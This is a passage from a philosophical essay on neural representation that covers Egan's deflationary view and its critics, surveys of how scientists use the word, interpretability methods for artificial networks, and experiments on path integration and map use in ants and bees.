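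Egan's first criticism of Shea, who ties content to the causes of a system's success, is that there are too many objective causal relations to choose from, and that Shea's way of choosing among them depends on the explainer's interests. In his replies to reviewers of *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea answers with the example of a rat that has learned to reach food from a location L, where there is a black dot on the floor. The firing of one place cell correlates both with being at L and with being near the dot. But earlier runs led to food because the rat set off from L, not because it was near the dot. Likewise, the presence of a fly helps a frog survive, but the fly's colour does not. Shea compares this to weighing scales, which respond to an object's mass even though its volume may correlate with its mass. He allows that this may not settle whether the frog's representation means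 "fly" or "flying nutritious object".

This rules out the dot regardless of anyone's interests, because the rat would have found the food without it. The frog is a harder case. An object's darkness doesn't nourish the frog, but it helps make the fibre fire, and that is also an objective causal fact. Shea therefore needs a reason to fix content by the causes of success rather than the causes of firing, and his reason is that the purpose of representational explanation is to explain success. Egan can reply that this is an explanatory purpose, and that Neander has a different one.

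Egan's second criticism is that reliable correlations explain the rat's success without mentioning content. Shea replies that the correlations may explain how the rat keeps reaching the same place, but not why reaching it counts as a success. He explains that by the feedback that stabilised the behaviour. Egan could add this history of feedback to her theory as another causal fact and still not call it content.

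### Does the search for vehicles require content?

Mace and Roskies object to Egan's distinction between vehicles, which she treats as real, and content, which she treats as a gloss on the theory. They argue that content is part of the theory, because researchers find a vehicle by first guessing its content. Egan must then either accept that researchers' interests determine vehicles as well as content, or become a realist about content.

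They concede that a finished theory might describe a piece of brain tissue in purely causal language. But they think an account of neuroscience shouldn't leave out something so central to how neuroscientists work. They call the distinction between theory and gloss a "verbal maneuver".

Egan replies that a guess about content can help researchers find a vehicle even if that content is not an essential property of the vehicle. A vision scientist may suppose that certain cells represent edges, work out precisely what makes them fire, and then revise the description. She adds that theorists want their theories to hold in environments where the original gloss would make no sense.

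Wolfgang, a reader of Egan's precis, argued that content comes first because research begins with abilities like knowing where an object is. Egan accepts that theorists describe what they want to explain in terms of content, but denies that the explanation must therefore be in terms of content too. In the earlier paper, she draws a comparison with biochemistry, which explains life through carbon-based molecular processes without appealing to a special life force.

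This principle seems right, and it means we can't infer what belongs in the theory from how researchers find a vehicle. Doctors may find a virus by looking for the cause of a fever, but the fever is not part of the virus. Mace and Roskies need the stronger premise that researchers who started from a different guess would have ended up with a different vehicle, and that no causal evidence could have shown either choice to be better. Egan needs different starting guesses to lead to the same vehicle. If one laboratory starts with "edge" and another with "change in brightness", experiments should eventually lead both to the same cells and the same features of their firing.

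Pragmatism about content might also extend to vehicles, the patterns of activity that carry the content. In the monkey experiment that Burnston discusses, researchers looked for motion and colour in the activity of a population of cells and found directions for both. A search for other variables could have found other directions in the same cells' activity. Interventions might show that only some of these directions affect what the monkey does. If many of them do, the choice of which to treat as vehicles may still depend on what the researchers want to explain.

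Other critics think Egan misdescribes the science. William Bechtel argues that much of the work on place cells aims to find out what the cells represent. Egan replies that the real achievement was establishing what makes the cells fire and how they control later behaviour, and that saying they "represent location" adds nothing of theoretical significance. Michael Rescorla points to Bayesian models of perception, which describe perceptual states as estimates of properties such as an object's shape, updated by the rules of probability. Egan answers that these models do not yet specify any internal states or causal processes that could be vehicles of content, so accepting them does not require positing representations.

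Together, the two replies make it hard to see what scientific practice could count against her. If a theory specifies a mechanism, she can say that content is a gloss on it, and if it doesn't, she can say that the theory is not yet about representations. In *Representationalism Defended*, Matthen accepts her distinction between mathematical and everyday content but thinks the relation between them shows how a perceiver is related to the world, which would make everyday content more than a gloss.

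### Cao, Chirimuuta and Richmond

Some pragmatists go further than Egan and let purposes help decide what counts as a representation at all. Rosa Cao argues in *Putting Representations to Use* (2022) that this depends on the explanatory context and on what scientists do with the activity they have detected. She requires that they be able to pick out the same activity again with some probe, and that they be able to change it and see the effects its supposed role predicts. The second condition excludes arbitrary groupings of neurons that merely correlate with something. So scientists' interests matter, but an experiment can still show that a proposed representation is not one.

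In *Evaluating Neural Representations*, a summary of part of *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), Chirimuuta asks what neuroscientists gain by talking about representation. Suppose a neuron in the visual cortex fires when a person looks at the edge of a table. Its firing has many causes, including the cells that feed into it, the cells that feed into those, the retina's response, and the table. The table matters most to a researcher who wants to know how brains guide action. Saying that the neuron represents an edge lets the researcher leave out the causes in between.

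Chirimuuta compares this to explaining why a warbler migrates. A physiologist might cite a change in the bird's hormones, while an evolutionary biologist can leave out the hormones and cite the food at its destination. Neither is wrong, and leaving out the hormones does not make the second explanation a fiction. The argument shows why talk of representations would be useful even if it described nothing beyond causes. Chirimuuta sets aside the question of whether there is anything more to describe, and the argument does not settle it.

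Andrew Richmond gives the most detailed account of how talk of representation helps scientists. In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, he argues that when scientists treat a brain as representing its environment, they use the structure of the environment as a model of the brain. One of his examples is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating the motions of the sun and moon. People who study it describe its gears in terms of those motions, because the relations among the motions are a good guide to how the gears turn one another.

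Richmond applies the same idea to a mouse that finds the most direct way home after a winding trip. If the mouse travels along a series of displacements d₁, d₂, …, dₙ, the way home is

h = −(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

If a mouse walks 3 metres east and 4 metres north from home, it can return by going 3 metres west and 4 metres south, or 5 metres in a straight line. This calculation is about space, but if the mouse reliably comes home this way, the calculation is also a rough model of what its brain does, which suggests looking for brain activity that tracks the running total of its movements. When the mouse gets lost, researchers can call the error a misrepresentation and set it aside, or study it if it looks informative.

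Evidence still constrains the choice of model. The firing of some hippocampal cells correlates with an animal's location and with the turn it is about to make. Richmond cites work by Euston and McNaughton, who found that the correlation with turns arises because animals drift to one side before they turn. He takes this as a good reason to model the cells in terms of location.

Richmond says he is not defining representation. Any system can be modelled by a great many others, so if being modelled by something were enough to represent it, everyone's hippocampus would represent everyone else's. He thinks philosophers should stop trying to define representation, much as an ecologist can explain a fall in fish numbers without deciding what all fish have in common. He also thinks this protects pragmatists from Neander's charge that their view turns into a rival view, because they would no longer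 be offering a theory of what representation is. But it doesn't answer Orlandi's question of why the structure of space is such a good model of a mouse's brain. A realist will say that this is because the brain represents space.

### Dennett's patterns and Sprevak's fictions

Daniel Dennett had earlier argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that content is useful for predicting behaviour. He observed that people often predict what a system will do by asking what it ought to do, given what it should believe and want. A person can predict many of a chess program's moves this way without knowing anything about its code. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in enough detail.

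He did not think that this made beliefs imaginary. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argued that a pattern is really present in some data if there is a more efficient way to describe the data than listing every element. Take a grid of 900 dots that a faulty printer has filled with alternating black and white blocks. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A shorter description gives the rule for the blocks and then lists the exceptions. If the printer gets a proportion p of the dots wrong at random, the list of exceptions needs at least about

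900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits

Specifying which dots are wrong takes 73 bits when 1% of them are wrong, 422 bits at 10% and 730 bits at 25%. At 50% it takes 900 bits, so the rule saves nothing and there is no pattern left. The saving does not depend on anyone noticing the pattern.

Two people may still prefer different patterns in the same data, with one accepting more exceptions to get a simpler rule. Dennett thought that both patterns could be real, and that there might be no further fact about which was correct. "Fly" and "food" could each describe most of what the frog snaps at, with different exceptions.

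Dennett's patterns are mainly in a system's behaviour, so they need not match any one state inside it. Egan separates her view from his because hers starts from internal states whose causal roles don't depend on how anyone interprets them. The difference matters for artificial networks because a user might predict a chatbot well by supposing that it wants to please, even if no single direction in its activations corresponds to that want.

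Fictionalists treat content as a useful pretence. Orlandi compares this to describing subatomic particles as tiny planets. Mark Sprevak examined this view of neural representation in 2013 but did not endorse it. Egan rejects it because neuroscientists think that representations cause things, and fictional things cannot. A fictionalist could answer that neural firing is real and is the cause, and that only its content is made up, but this version is hard to tell apart from Egan's own view. Richmond distinguishes his approach from fictionalism because a fictionalist explains the science by imagining that neurons have a special property of representing, whereas he does not mention such a property at all.

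### Cognition without content

Dan Hutto and Erik Myin think that basic forms of cognition have no content, and they would rather say so than keep the word for convenience. Their argument, which they call the hard problem of content, starts from what scientists can observe, such as that a tree's rings vary with its age. This correlation does not give the rings content that could be true or false. Hutto and Myin hold that adding a biological function does not help, because a state can have the function of responding to flies, and can fail to respond, without having true or false content about flies. Theorists must then give up content, as Hutto and Myin do, hope to find some other natural basis for it, or accept it as something basic that nothing else explains.

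Egan offers a fourth option, which is to keep content but confine it to the gloss. Hutto and Myin reply to views of this kind in *Deflating deflationism about mental representation*. The paper argues that if the deflationists are right, then some cognition has no content, which is Hutto and Myin's position. On the frog, the two sides now disagree very little. Both think that a complete causal account of the snap need not mention content, and they differ mainly about whether to keep using the word "content".

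Richmond describes a more substantial dispute among scientists about the motor cortex, a brain region that controls movement. Some researchers treat its neurons as tuned to variables such as arm position, and model the region as computing with those variables. Others model its activity as a system that evolves from one state to the next under its own dynamics and drives the muscles. Richmond thinks philosophers should have the same debate and judge each approach by how well its models predict and generalise. That would test whether representational models are worth using for a given region, but it would not answer Hutto and Myin, who hold that even a successful representational model does not give the neurons content.

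Content is harder to dismiss in the case of human thought. Chirimuuta, in *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, argues that if a science considers only causes from the start, its failure to find meaning is no evidence against meaning. Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, says she never asked anyone to choose between the scientific picture and the everyday one. She rejects the assumption that a scientific explanation of an ability to think about the world must itself be stated in terms of content.

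### Does interpretability turn statistics into things?

Egan told Middlebrooks (2025) that the issue matters because of the conclusions people draw, for instance that science has made a lot of progress in understanding consciousness or rational decision-making. *Reify This* (Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht, 2026) raises a similar worry about artificial networks. It accuses researchers in AI interpretability, the field that tries to explain how AI systems work, of reification, or treating an abstraction as a thing. The paper followed an encyclical in which Pope Leo XIV called for more interpretability research. At the encyclical's launch, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah spoke of finding internal states in AI systems "that functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease".

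Weatherby and colleagues draw a comparison with IQ. In the early twentieth century, psychologists such as Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. They used factor analysis, which replaces many correlated measurements with a few underlying variables, and took the main one to be general intelligence. Following the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, Weatherby and colleagues object that the method will produce such a variable from anything, including data on oak trees, boat speeds, cat whiskers and film reviews.

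An invented case, based on an argument that the psychologist Godfrey Thomson made against Spearman in 1916, shows how this can happen. Suppose that a mind has 1,000 unrelated abilities, each equally important, and that each of ten tests draws on 300 of them at random. Any two tests will have about 90 abilities in common, so their scores will have a correlation of about 90/300, or 0.3. When k tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the largest component accounts for this share of the variation in scores:

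(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With ten tests and a correlation of 0.3 between each pair, the first component accounts for 37% of the variance and each of the other nine for 7%. The first component looks like a general ability, but no single ability in this mind corresponds to it.

Interpretability researchers often use sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations by adding together a few directions at a time from a much larger collection. Researchers label each direction according to the inputs that activate it most strongly. Like factor analysis, a sparse autoencoder will return directions whether or not the network being studied uses them, and the results depend on choices such as the size of the collection. *Methodological disaster zone*, written by researchers in the field, describes training these tools as more art than science, and notes that they do worse than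 simple baselines on the AxBench benchmark.

The comparison with IQ is a fair warning about correlations, but an important difference is that researchers can change a direction in a network's activations and see what happens. Spearman had only test scores and could not directly increase someone's general intelligence.

Several kinds of evidence would help to answer the charge. Different methods, and repeated runs of the same method, should find the same directions. Such agreement would not be enough alone, because in Thomson's case every new set of tests would also produce a general component. Changing a direction should also have the effects that its label predicts on tasks not used to find it, and do so more selectively than an equally large change in a random direction. The changes should stay within the range that occurs in the network's ordinary use, since a large enough change might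 produce the behaviour through a mechanism that the network never otherwise uses.

Those tests concern the vehicle, and a direction could pass them all even if researchers had labelled it wrongly. To check a label like "desperate", they would need inputs that fit it but not its rivals, and inputs that fit a rival but not it, such as a desperate plea that never mentions failure and a cheerful story about failing an exam. If activation along the direction were high for inputs like the plea and low for inputs like the story, "desperate" would be a better label than "failure". Egan could accept that result too, as part of the ecological component of her theory.

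## Surveys of what scientists mean by representation

Egan and her critics disagree about what cognitive scientists do. Egan treats content as a gloss on their theories, while Mace and Roskies treat it as part of them. Surveys can test some of this by showing which descriptions of a result researchers will accept and what those researchers commit themselves to. But surveys can't establish whether brain states have contents, because a whole profession can be wrong, as chemists were when they agreed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston.

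### Favela and Machery's four studies

The philosophers Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, described brain recordings to researchers and asked how they would put the results into words. They sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and also advertised online. In all, 736 people finished the survey. Favela and Machery excluded some of them, including people who could not say what the survey had been about, and analysed answers from 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. Nearly nine in ten of the scientists were in the United States.

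Participants read about invented experiments that recorded brain activity while people looked at pictures, mostly of faces and houses. They then rated six statements on a scale from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"). Three implied that the activity had content: that it represented the faces, was about them, or identified them. Two were causal: that it responded to the faces, or processed them. The sixth was that it carried information about them.

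On average, neuroscientists and psychologists accepted the causal statements and the one about information. For "represents", "is about" and "identifies", their average answer in the first study was "neither agree nor disagree". Answers clustered around the average rather than splitting between strong agreement and strong disagreement. Yet a very large majority in all three disciplines answered yes when asked, "Does cognition involve representations?"

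Each study also looked at a condition that might matter for representation:

| Study | What participants read | Result for "represents" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The recording came from a single neuron, or from a whole brain area | Little or no difference |
| 2 | The area responded only to faces, or to faces and houses | Psychologists were more willing to say it if the area responded only to faces (by 0.3 standard deviations); no clear effect for neuroscientists |
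| 3 | The area's activity correlated with faces, or it also belonged to a wider network for recognising them | No effect found |
| 4 | The face area responded, once, to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to say that it misrepresented the house |

Answers differed very little between disciplines. In the first three studies, a participant's discipline accounted for 0.3% or less of the variation in answers, while the choice among the six statements accounted for about a fifth. The fourth study showed a larger gap between disciplines. Scientists were more reluctant than philosophers to say that the brain had made an error, although Favela and Machery had predicted that scientists would agree that it had made one.

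Favela and Machery conclude that scientists' concept of representation seems imprecise. Scientists seemed to have no settled view about the scale at which representations occur, or about whether the brain has to use them. Favela and Machery also suggest that scientists may not distinguish representations from natural signs, such as smoke, which indicates fire but cannot misrepresent it.

### Uncertain about the word, or about the evidence?

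The neutral answers could also have come from participants with a precise definition of representation. A neuroscientist might hold that a state represents faces only if the brain uses it to recognise them. The scenarios mostly described a correlation, so "neither agree nor disagree" was the right answer for this person. The third study counts against this explanation but does not rule it out. It presented the area as part of a face-recognition network by highlighting its connections, and participants were no more willing to say "represents". But connections are weaker evidence of use than an experiment in which disabling the area impaired recognition, so a participant with this strict definition could still have withheld judgement.

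The result about error is open to the same doubt. A reader of Favela and Machery's *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation"* (2024) suggested that scientists might want to know much more about what a brain area does before calling its response a mistake. The reply accepted that the data could not exclude this, but noted that the fusiform face area is well known for processing faces. A scientist might also consider a single response to a house to be noise rather than a misrepresentation.

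Another reader, Inman Harvey, questioned what the "yes" answers mean. Some researchers use representations to explain cognition, while others think representations themselves need explaining. Both groups would say that cognition involves representations, without noticing how much they disagree.

Favela and Machery have become more tolerant of the imprecision. A preprint of the same study, *The Untenable Status Quo* (2022), argued that the concept "should be reformed or eliminated from use". The published paper favours neither option. In the precis, they doubt that either would succeed, because philosophers have little influence on neuroscience and the word is already everywhere. They add a third option, living with an imprecise concept, as biologists have done with "gene".

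In a later paper, they suggested that loose usage may even help different fields to communicate, according to the podcast Brain Inspired, where they discussed the paper. The neuroscientist John Krakauer replied that this was "a sad fate for a concept as deep and important as representation". Krakauer's *Where did real representations go* summarises their argument as starting from the premise that the word probably does not refer to anything real. A survey of opinion gives little support to that premise, which is about brains.

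### An earlier survey of neuroscientists

Vilarroya (2017), in *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, asked scientists how they define representation, whether anyone can measure it, and at what scale to look for it. The survey went to 266 scientists who had recently published papers that used "represent" to mean standing for something, and 102 replied. About half of the 266 studied place cells. The others used multivariate pattern analysis, which trains a statistical classifier to tell from a brain scan, for example, what a person is looking at.

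The respondents' definitions varied widely, but all except one respondent mentioned both something neural and something in the environment. Vilarroya sorted the link between the two into four kinds, based on the verbs respondents chose. Neural activity might point to a feature of the environment, carry information about it, encode it, or map it. These links require different things of neural activity, since a map has to share some of the structure of what it maps and a mere correlate does not. Vilarroya thinks most respondents could accept a minimal definition, in which a representation is a pattern of activity that the brain's own processes treat as a stand-in for something in the environment.

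Nearly all respondents accepted representations at any scale, from single cells to large networks, which fits Favela and Machery's first study. They were just as flexible about which statistical measure to use. But one respondent warned that some so-called representations will be "merely epiphenomenal", meaning that they tell the experimenter something but have no direct relationship to how the brain operates.

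Vilarroya shares this concern and imagines a scientist who finds brain activity that reliably occurs with things weighing less than 125 grams. Before saying that the brain represents that category, the scientist should have independent evidence that the category matters to the animal, such as an effect on its behaviour. The requirement comes partly from Vilarroya's reading of the literature, so the survey does not show how many neuroscientists would insist on it.

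### Can an ambiguous word do useful work?

Richmond's *Commentary* (2023) objects that Favela and Machery's survey tested only whether scientists can sort brain activity into representations and everything else. Scientists also use concepts in other ways. Some study disinformation as a virus, and others model traffic as a fluid, because the mathematics developed for viruses and fluids is helpful. A survey that asked them whether traffic is a fluid would not capture this use of the concept.

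The comparison is limited because traffic researchers do not believe that traffic is a fluid, whereas most of Favela and Machery's participants said that cognition does involve representations. If they meant this literally, we can ask what they thought they were committed to, though they may not have meant much by it. Baker, in *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, was "somewhat put off" by the survey's label "mainstream representationalism", which might describe only the wide use of a word. In *Reply to Ben Baker*, Favela and Machery say they wanted to show that scientists are committed to representations but "do not really know" what the word means.

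*Experimental philosophy of science* (2026) proposes a better way to test usefulness, by varying the concept people have in mind and seeing how their work on a task changes. It cites an experiment in which the psychologist Tania Lombrozo described a toy system to two groups of laypeople. One group learned what the system's parts were for, and the other how they worked. When they later judged what had caused what, the first group seemed to ask whether the effect would have happened without the cause, and the second seemed to look for something that passed from cause to effect.

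In a similar study, researchers could tell some neuroscientists that certain cells "represent" an animal's location and others that the cells "respond to" it, then compare the experiments each group designs. If the first group designed better experiments, that would support the pragmatists' claim that talk of content is useful. Realists would expect the same result, so it would not show which view is right.

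Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, argue that nobody can yet make the concept precise. Neuroscientists use it to explain how nervous systems perceive, remember and decide, but they do not know whether successful explanations will refer to single neurons, whole networks or changes over time, or which features of the environment will matter. Even "working memory" and "decision-making" have several possible meanings. A strict definition now could exclude the right candidates without evidence.

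Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa object when researchers use the word "representation" only for social or professional gain, or for something other than explaining cognition. They also think scientists ordinarily use the word with some discipline. For example, pressing on a closed eye can make you see spots of light, because neurons in the retina respond to pressure as well as to light. Scientists still say these neurons represent light, because only their response to light is relevant to vision.

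This way of talking seems sensible, but both sides can explain it. A realist may say that the content is light because of the retina's function, and Egan may say that scientists choose "light" because they want to explain vision.

One reader objected that scientists who cannot say what a successful explanation would look like will not recognise one. That seems too strong, since a theory that predicted when people misremember would be a success even if nobody had foreseen its form. The same reader argued that no amount of data on firing rates will settle what the firing is about. This is a better objection, but it does not show that the word "representation" hinders research into causes.

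Favela and Machery use a dispute about brain scans to illustrate the harm done by the ambiguity of "representation". When people retrieve and use concepts, brain areas that control movement are sometimes active. Some researchers take this activity to be part of how the brain represents the concepts, while critics call it incidental. Favela and Machery doubt that anyone can resolve the dispute without a clearer idea of representation. But much of the dispute is about whether the activity helps people use the concepts. If disrupting those areas made this harder, the activity would not be incidental, whatever anyone meant by "represent". The ambiguity does more harm when readers mistake a claim about correlation for a claim about effects.

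### Assumptions in machine-learning papers

Favela and Machery wanted a broader sample but had trouble recruiting scientists, and their results do not cover AI researchers. Evidence about what machine learning researchers mean by representation comes mainly from reviews of what they write.

Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, asked whether papers treat the structure in a network's activations as something that exists independently or as something that people construct. A search of four databases for well-cited papers from 2005 to 2025 produced 27 candidates, which Culcu narrowed to ten and then to five. The classification used three questions:

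1. Does the paper treat neurons and features as things in their own right, or only as positions in a web of relations? The second answer is "eliminative structuralism".
2. Do networks discover structure in the data or the world, or do the design and training of the network impose it? If they impose it, the position is "structural idealism".
3. If networks discover it, is it a pattern in the physical world ("structural realism") or an abstract mathematical object ("non-eliminative structuralism")?

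Culcu classified three papers as structural idealism, one as eliminative structuralism, one as non-eliminative structuralism, and none as structural realism. Culcu concluded that machine learning has "overwhelmingly" adopted the pragmatic view that networks construct useful representations rather than discover truths.

Five papers are far too few for that conclusion. Even if 45% of all papers on the subject were realist, a random sample of five would contain no realist papers about one time in twenty, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. Culcu also chose papers partly for being understandable without specialist knowledge, so the sample was not random, and no second person checked the coding.

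Culcu's reading of the best-known of the five, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* by Zachary Lipton, is also problematic. Culcu's main evidence that Lipton regards structure as imposed is a passage about why people want models to be interpretable. But someone can want an explanation of a network for practical reasons and still think the explanation describes something that was already there.

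Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, examined many more papers, though they asked about causal claims and not about realism. They graded 186 claims from 50 papers on a three-step scale that comes from Judea Pearl. Their example is a language model that refuses some requests:

1. Association: a layer's activations predict whether the model will refuse.
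2. Intervention: changing those activations changes how often it refuses.
3. Counterfactual: for one harmful request that the model answered, a particular change to the activations would have made it refuse.

Each claim received one grade for its evidence and another for its wording. The wording of roughly half the claims could suggest a higher step than the evidence reached. For instance, researchers might change some activations, see the output change, and write that they had found "the" circuit for a behaviour, although other circuits might produce it too. A smaller audit of ten papers, *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), calls on researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal conclusions.

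The figure of one half depends on how the graders interpreted verbs such as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues call their study a pilot and acknowledge that some of these verbs may just be conventional in the field. Baker and colleagues report that machine-learning researchers fairly often call a state a representation merely because it carries information. An author who uses "encodes" in that sense claims only an association, so has not overstated anything.

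Usage varies even among papers that try to be careful. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes six levels of claim about a network's features and uses "representation" for the weakest. At that level, a decoder only has to predict some variable better with the activations than without them. Joshi and colleagues, by contrast, hold that such evidence does not justify saying that a model represents refusal.

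The word "feature" has a similar problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that researchers use it for both vehicles and their contents. A "red feature" might be a direction in a network's activations (the vehicle) or the redness in a picture (the content). Evidence that the direction affects the output concerns only the vehicle. The highest of the six levels in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* requires correct predictions about new interventions, but even that is a standard for causal explanations, not for content.

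Machine-learning researchers may also mean something different by "representation" than neuroscientists do. *Intro to the Symposium*, by Sprevak and Fallon, describes a paper in which Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that AI's concept of representation differs from cognitive science's in how it treats content, misrepresentation and use. If so, Favela and Machery's results are a poor guide to what AI researchers mean. A survey could test this by giving AI researchers the same scenarios, with a network layer in place of the face area.

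## Behavioural experiments on animals

A behavioural experiment can provide evidence for an internal state that nobody has recorded. The experimenter looks for behaviour that present stimuli cannot explain. If two animals in identical surroundings act differently because of what happened to them earlier, their pasts must have left some trace in them. That trace could be an injury that causes a limp, so the experimenter also has to rule out simpler causes of this kind and show that the animal uses the trace.

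### Ants on stilts

Desert ants wander in search of food and then run straight home. They do this by path integration, keeping a running total of their movements as the mouse in Richmond's example does. They take their directions from the sky. In 2006, Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf tested whether the ants measure distance by their steps.

Experimenters trained ants to walk 10 metres from the nest to a feeder along a plain grey channel. At the feeder, they glued pig bristles to the legs of some ants as stilts and cut the legs of others down to stumps. Each ant then ran for home in a parallel channel with no nest, and the experimenters noted where it stopped running and began to pace back and forth in search of the entrance. Each group had 25 ants.

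The table compares the results with two simple predictions, which scale the normal ants' distance by the change in stride or in speed:

| Legs on the way home | Average stride | Walking speed | Prediction: same number of strides | Prediction: same walking time | Observed (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 13.0 mm | 0.31 m/s | 10.2 m | 10.2 m | 10.2 m |
| Stilts | 14.8 mm | 0.29 m/s | 11.6 m | 9.5 m | 15.3 m |
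| Stumps | 8.6 mm | 0.14 m/s | 6.7 m | 4.6 m | 5.75 m |

The best rival explanation was that ants measure time. The results from the ants on stilts rule this out, because those ants walked slightly slower than normal ants and still overshot. The altered legs themselves did not confuse the ants either. When the same ants later walked both to the feeder and back on stilts or stumps, they searched at 10.55 and 10.25 metres respectively.

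The size of the overshoot is harder to explain, since strides 14% longer took the ants 50% further. The experimenters had measured strides in different ants, and strides lengthen with speed. Assuming a speed of 0.48 metres per second raised the prediction to 14.25 metres, but the ants on stilts had not walked that fast. In a follow-up the next year, the team compared strides at a common stepping rate and found good agreement. Ants also measure distance by the movement of the ground across their eyes, and *Two distance memories in desert ants* describes the interaction between the two methods as still unclear.

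Anti-representationalists usually explain navigation by what animals can detect in their surroundings. In *Animal navigation without mental representation*, van Woerkum (2023) argues that animals learn to detect patterns in their environment over time, as albatrosses do with smells over the ocean, and that describing them as having maps may project a human invention onto them. The grey channel had no such pattern, yet where an ant searched depended on the legs it had used on the way out, so it must have kept some record of that walk. An anti-representationalist can accept that this record exists but deny that it represents anything.

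A realist about the ant's record of its journey has to say what the record represents. If it represents distance, an ant on stilts misrepresents how far it has come. If it represents strides, about 770 of them for 10 metres, the record is correct, and the ant goes wrong because its strides have changed length. Millikan's theory supports the distance reading, because tracking distance is what got past ants home. Neander's seems to support the stride reading, because strides are what the mechanism can respond to. Both readings predict that the ant will search for its nest in the same place.

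### Do honeybees have a map?

*Unpacking the navigation toolbox* gives a minimum requirement for a map that most investigators accept: the animal represents several locations in a single coordinate system and can use it to work out a path between any two of them. A record of one journey home is much less than this. The usual evidence for a map is that the animal takes a shortcut it has never taken before.

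Such evidence has often proved fragile. James Gould reported that honeybees took new shortcuts between two feeding sites, but later researchers could reproduce this only when bees at one site could see prominent landmarks at the other, so the bees may simply have flown towards the landmarks. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a 2026 meta-analysis, describes this case but is mainly about a maze in which the psychologist Edward Tolman blocked rats' usual path and offered them many new ones. Only about 17% of the studies, including Tolman's own, found a significant preference for the shortcut. In Tolman's maze, a bright light stood directly behind the food, so his rats may also have headed towards something they could see.

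In *Honey bees navigate according to a map-like spatial memory*, Menzel, Greggers and colleagues (2005) used radar to record the complete flights of bees that they had caught leaving the hive or a feeder and released elsewhere. A displaced bee typically began by flying the course that would have been right from where it was caught. When this failed to bring it to its goal, it turned and flew there by a route it had not used before.

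Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, showed with a simulated neural network that an insect could find its way using separate memories. In an explanation of this kind, the bee remembers each familiar landmark together with a home vector, which is the direction and distance from that landmark to the hive. When lost, it recognises two landmarks, L₁ and L₂, and flies the average of their home vectors:

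(L₁H + L₂H) / 2

The bee never has to combine the landmarks into a map.

*Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map* (Cheeseman, Millar, Menzel and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment designed to separate the two explanations. Bees take compass directions from the sun and use an internal clock to allow for its movement. The researchers anaesthetised bees for six hours, which sets the clock back. A bee following a remembered instruction like "fly northeast for 100 metres" should then go the wrong way, but a bee that works out its course from features of the terrain should not.

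In the first experiment, the skyline around the release site rose no more than 2 degrees, about the limit of what a bee can see. Untreated bees set off on an average bearing of 322 degrees and anaesthetised bees on 24 degrees, a difference of 62 degrees. If the same error had affected the second part of the flight, a bee starting 400 metres from the hive would have flown 400 metres and ended up 412 metres from the hive. But 19 of the 24 anaesthetised bees got home, compared with 11 of the 13 untreated bees. After the initial flight, the anaesthetised bees took 154 seconds on average and the untreated bees took 140.

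With so few bees, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in success runs from 31 percentage points worse to 20 points better. Many bees must also have done some searching, because both groups flew about 1.5 kilometres after the first leg, well over the straight-line distance.

Cheung, Collett and colleagues (2014), in *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees*, objected that the study had tested only one alternative to a map. Insects can also steer without a compass, by comparing what they see with remembered views. Cheung and colleagues built a virtual model of the field and compared the skyline at the feeder, as seen by a bee facing the hive, with the skylines at two release points. At both points the best match came when the simulated bee faced roughly towards the hive. They also suspected that the anaesthetic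 had erased the bees' record of the way home instead of shifting their compass, because at least 8 of the 24 anaesthetised bees in the first experiment initially flew towards the feeder.

The biologist Fred Dyer, who signed that letter, had told Scientific American that the study was good evidence against one kind of vector addition but did not convince him that bees have a map. That seems a fair reading of the main result. Menzel's side can answer that the skyline in the first experiment was too low for bees to make out much of it. But Cheung and colleagues point out that a flying bee also sees the ground, and Menzel's group itself thinks that patterns on the ground guided the bees.

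### New results on insects

An experiment on ants helps to show why a clock shift might leave view-based steering intact. In *Updating an allocentric goal from lateralised egocentric visual memories*, Wystrach, Le Moël and colleagues (2026) held 28 ants of two species in place on top of a ball that turned under their feet. They set the ants down in the middle of a familiar route and tested each one facing in eight directions. The ants tended to turn towards the correct route whichever way they faced, but they did not do so in unfamiliar surroundings.

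Wystrach and colleagues conclude that a familiar view sets a goal direction, which the ant holds in memory and compares with its sun compass. To rule out the simplest explanation, that the view directly triggers a left or right turn, they used a mirror to move the sun's apparent position by 180 degrees. The view of the ground and plants stayed the same, so a direct trigger would have kept producing the same turn, but all six ants whose route lay to one side reversed direction within a second.

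If bees work in the same way, a constant compass error cancels out. Suppose a bee's true heading is h and its compass is wrong by s, so that it reads h + s. If it tries to follow a direction g that it stored before the error arose, it turns until h + s = g, and flies off course by s. But if a familiar view calls for a turn of t, the bee sets a new goal of h + s + t. It then steers by the difference between goal and compass reading:

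(h + s + t) − (h + s) = t

The ants turned the wrong way because the error appeared after they had set the goal. In the bees, the error was there before they took off, so any goal they set from a view during the flight would have been sound and their turn correct. The clock-shift result is therefore little reason to favour a map over remembered views.

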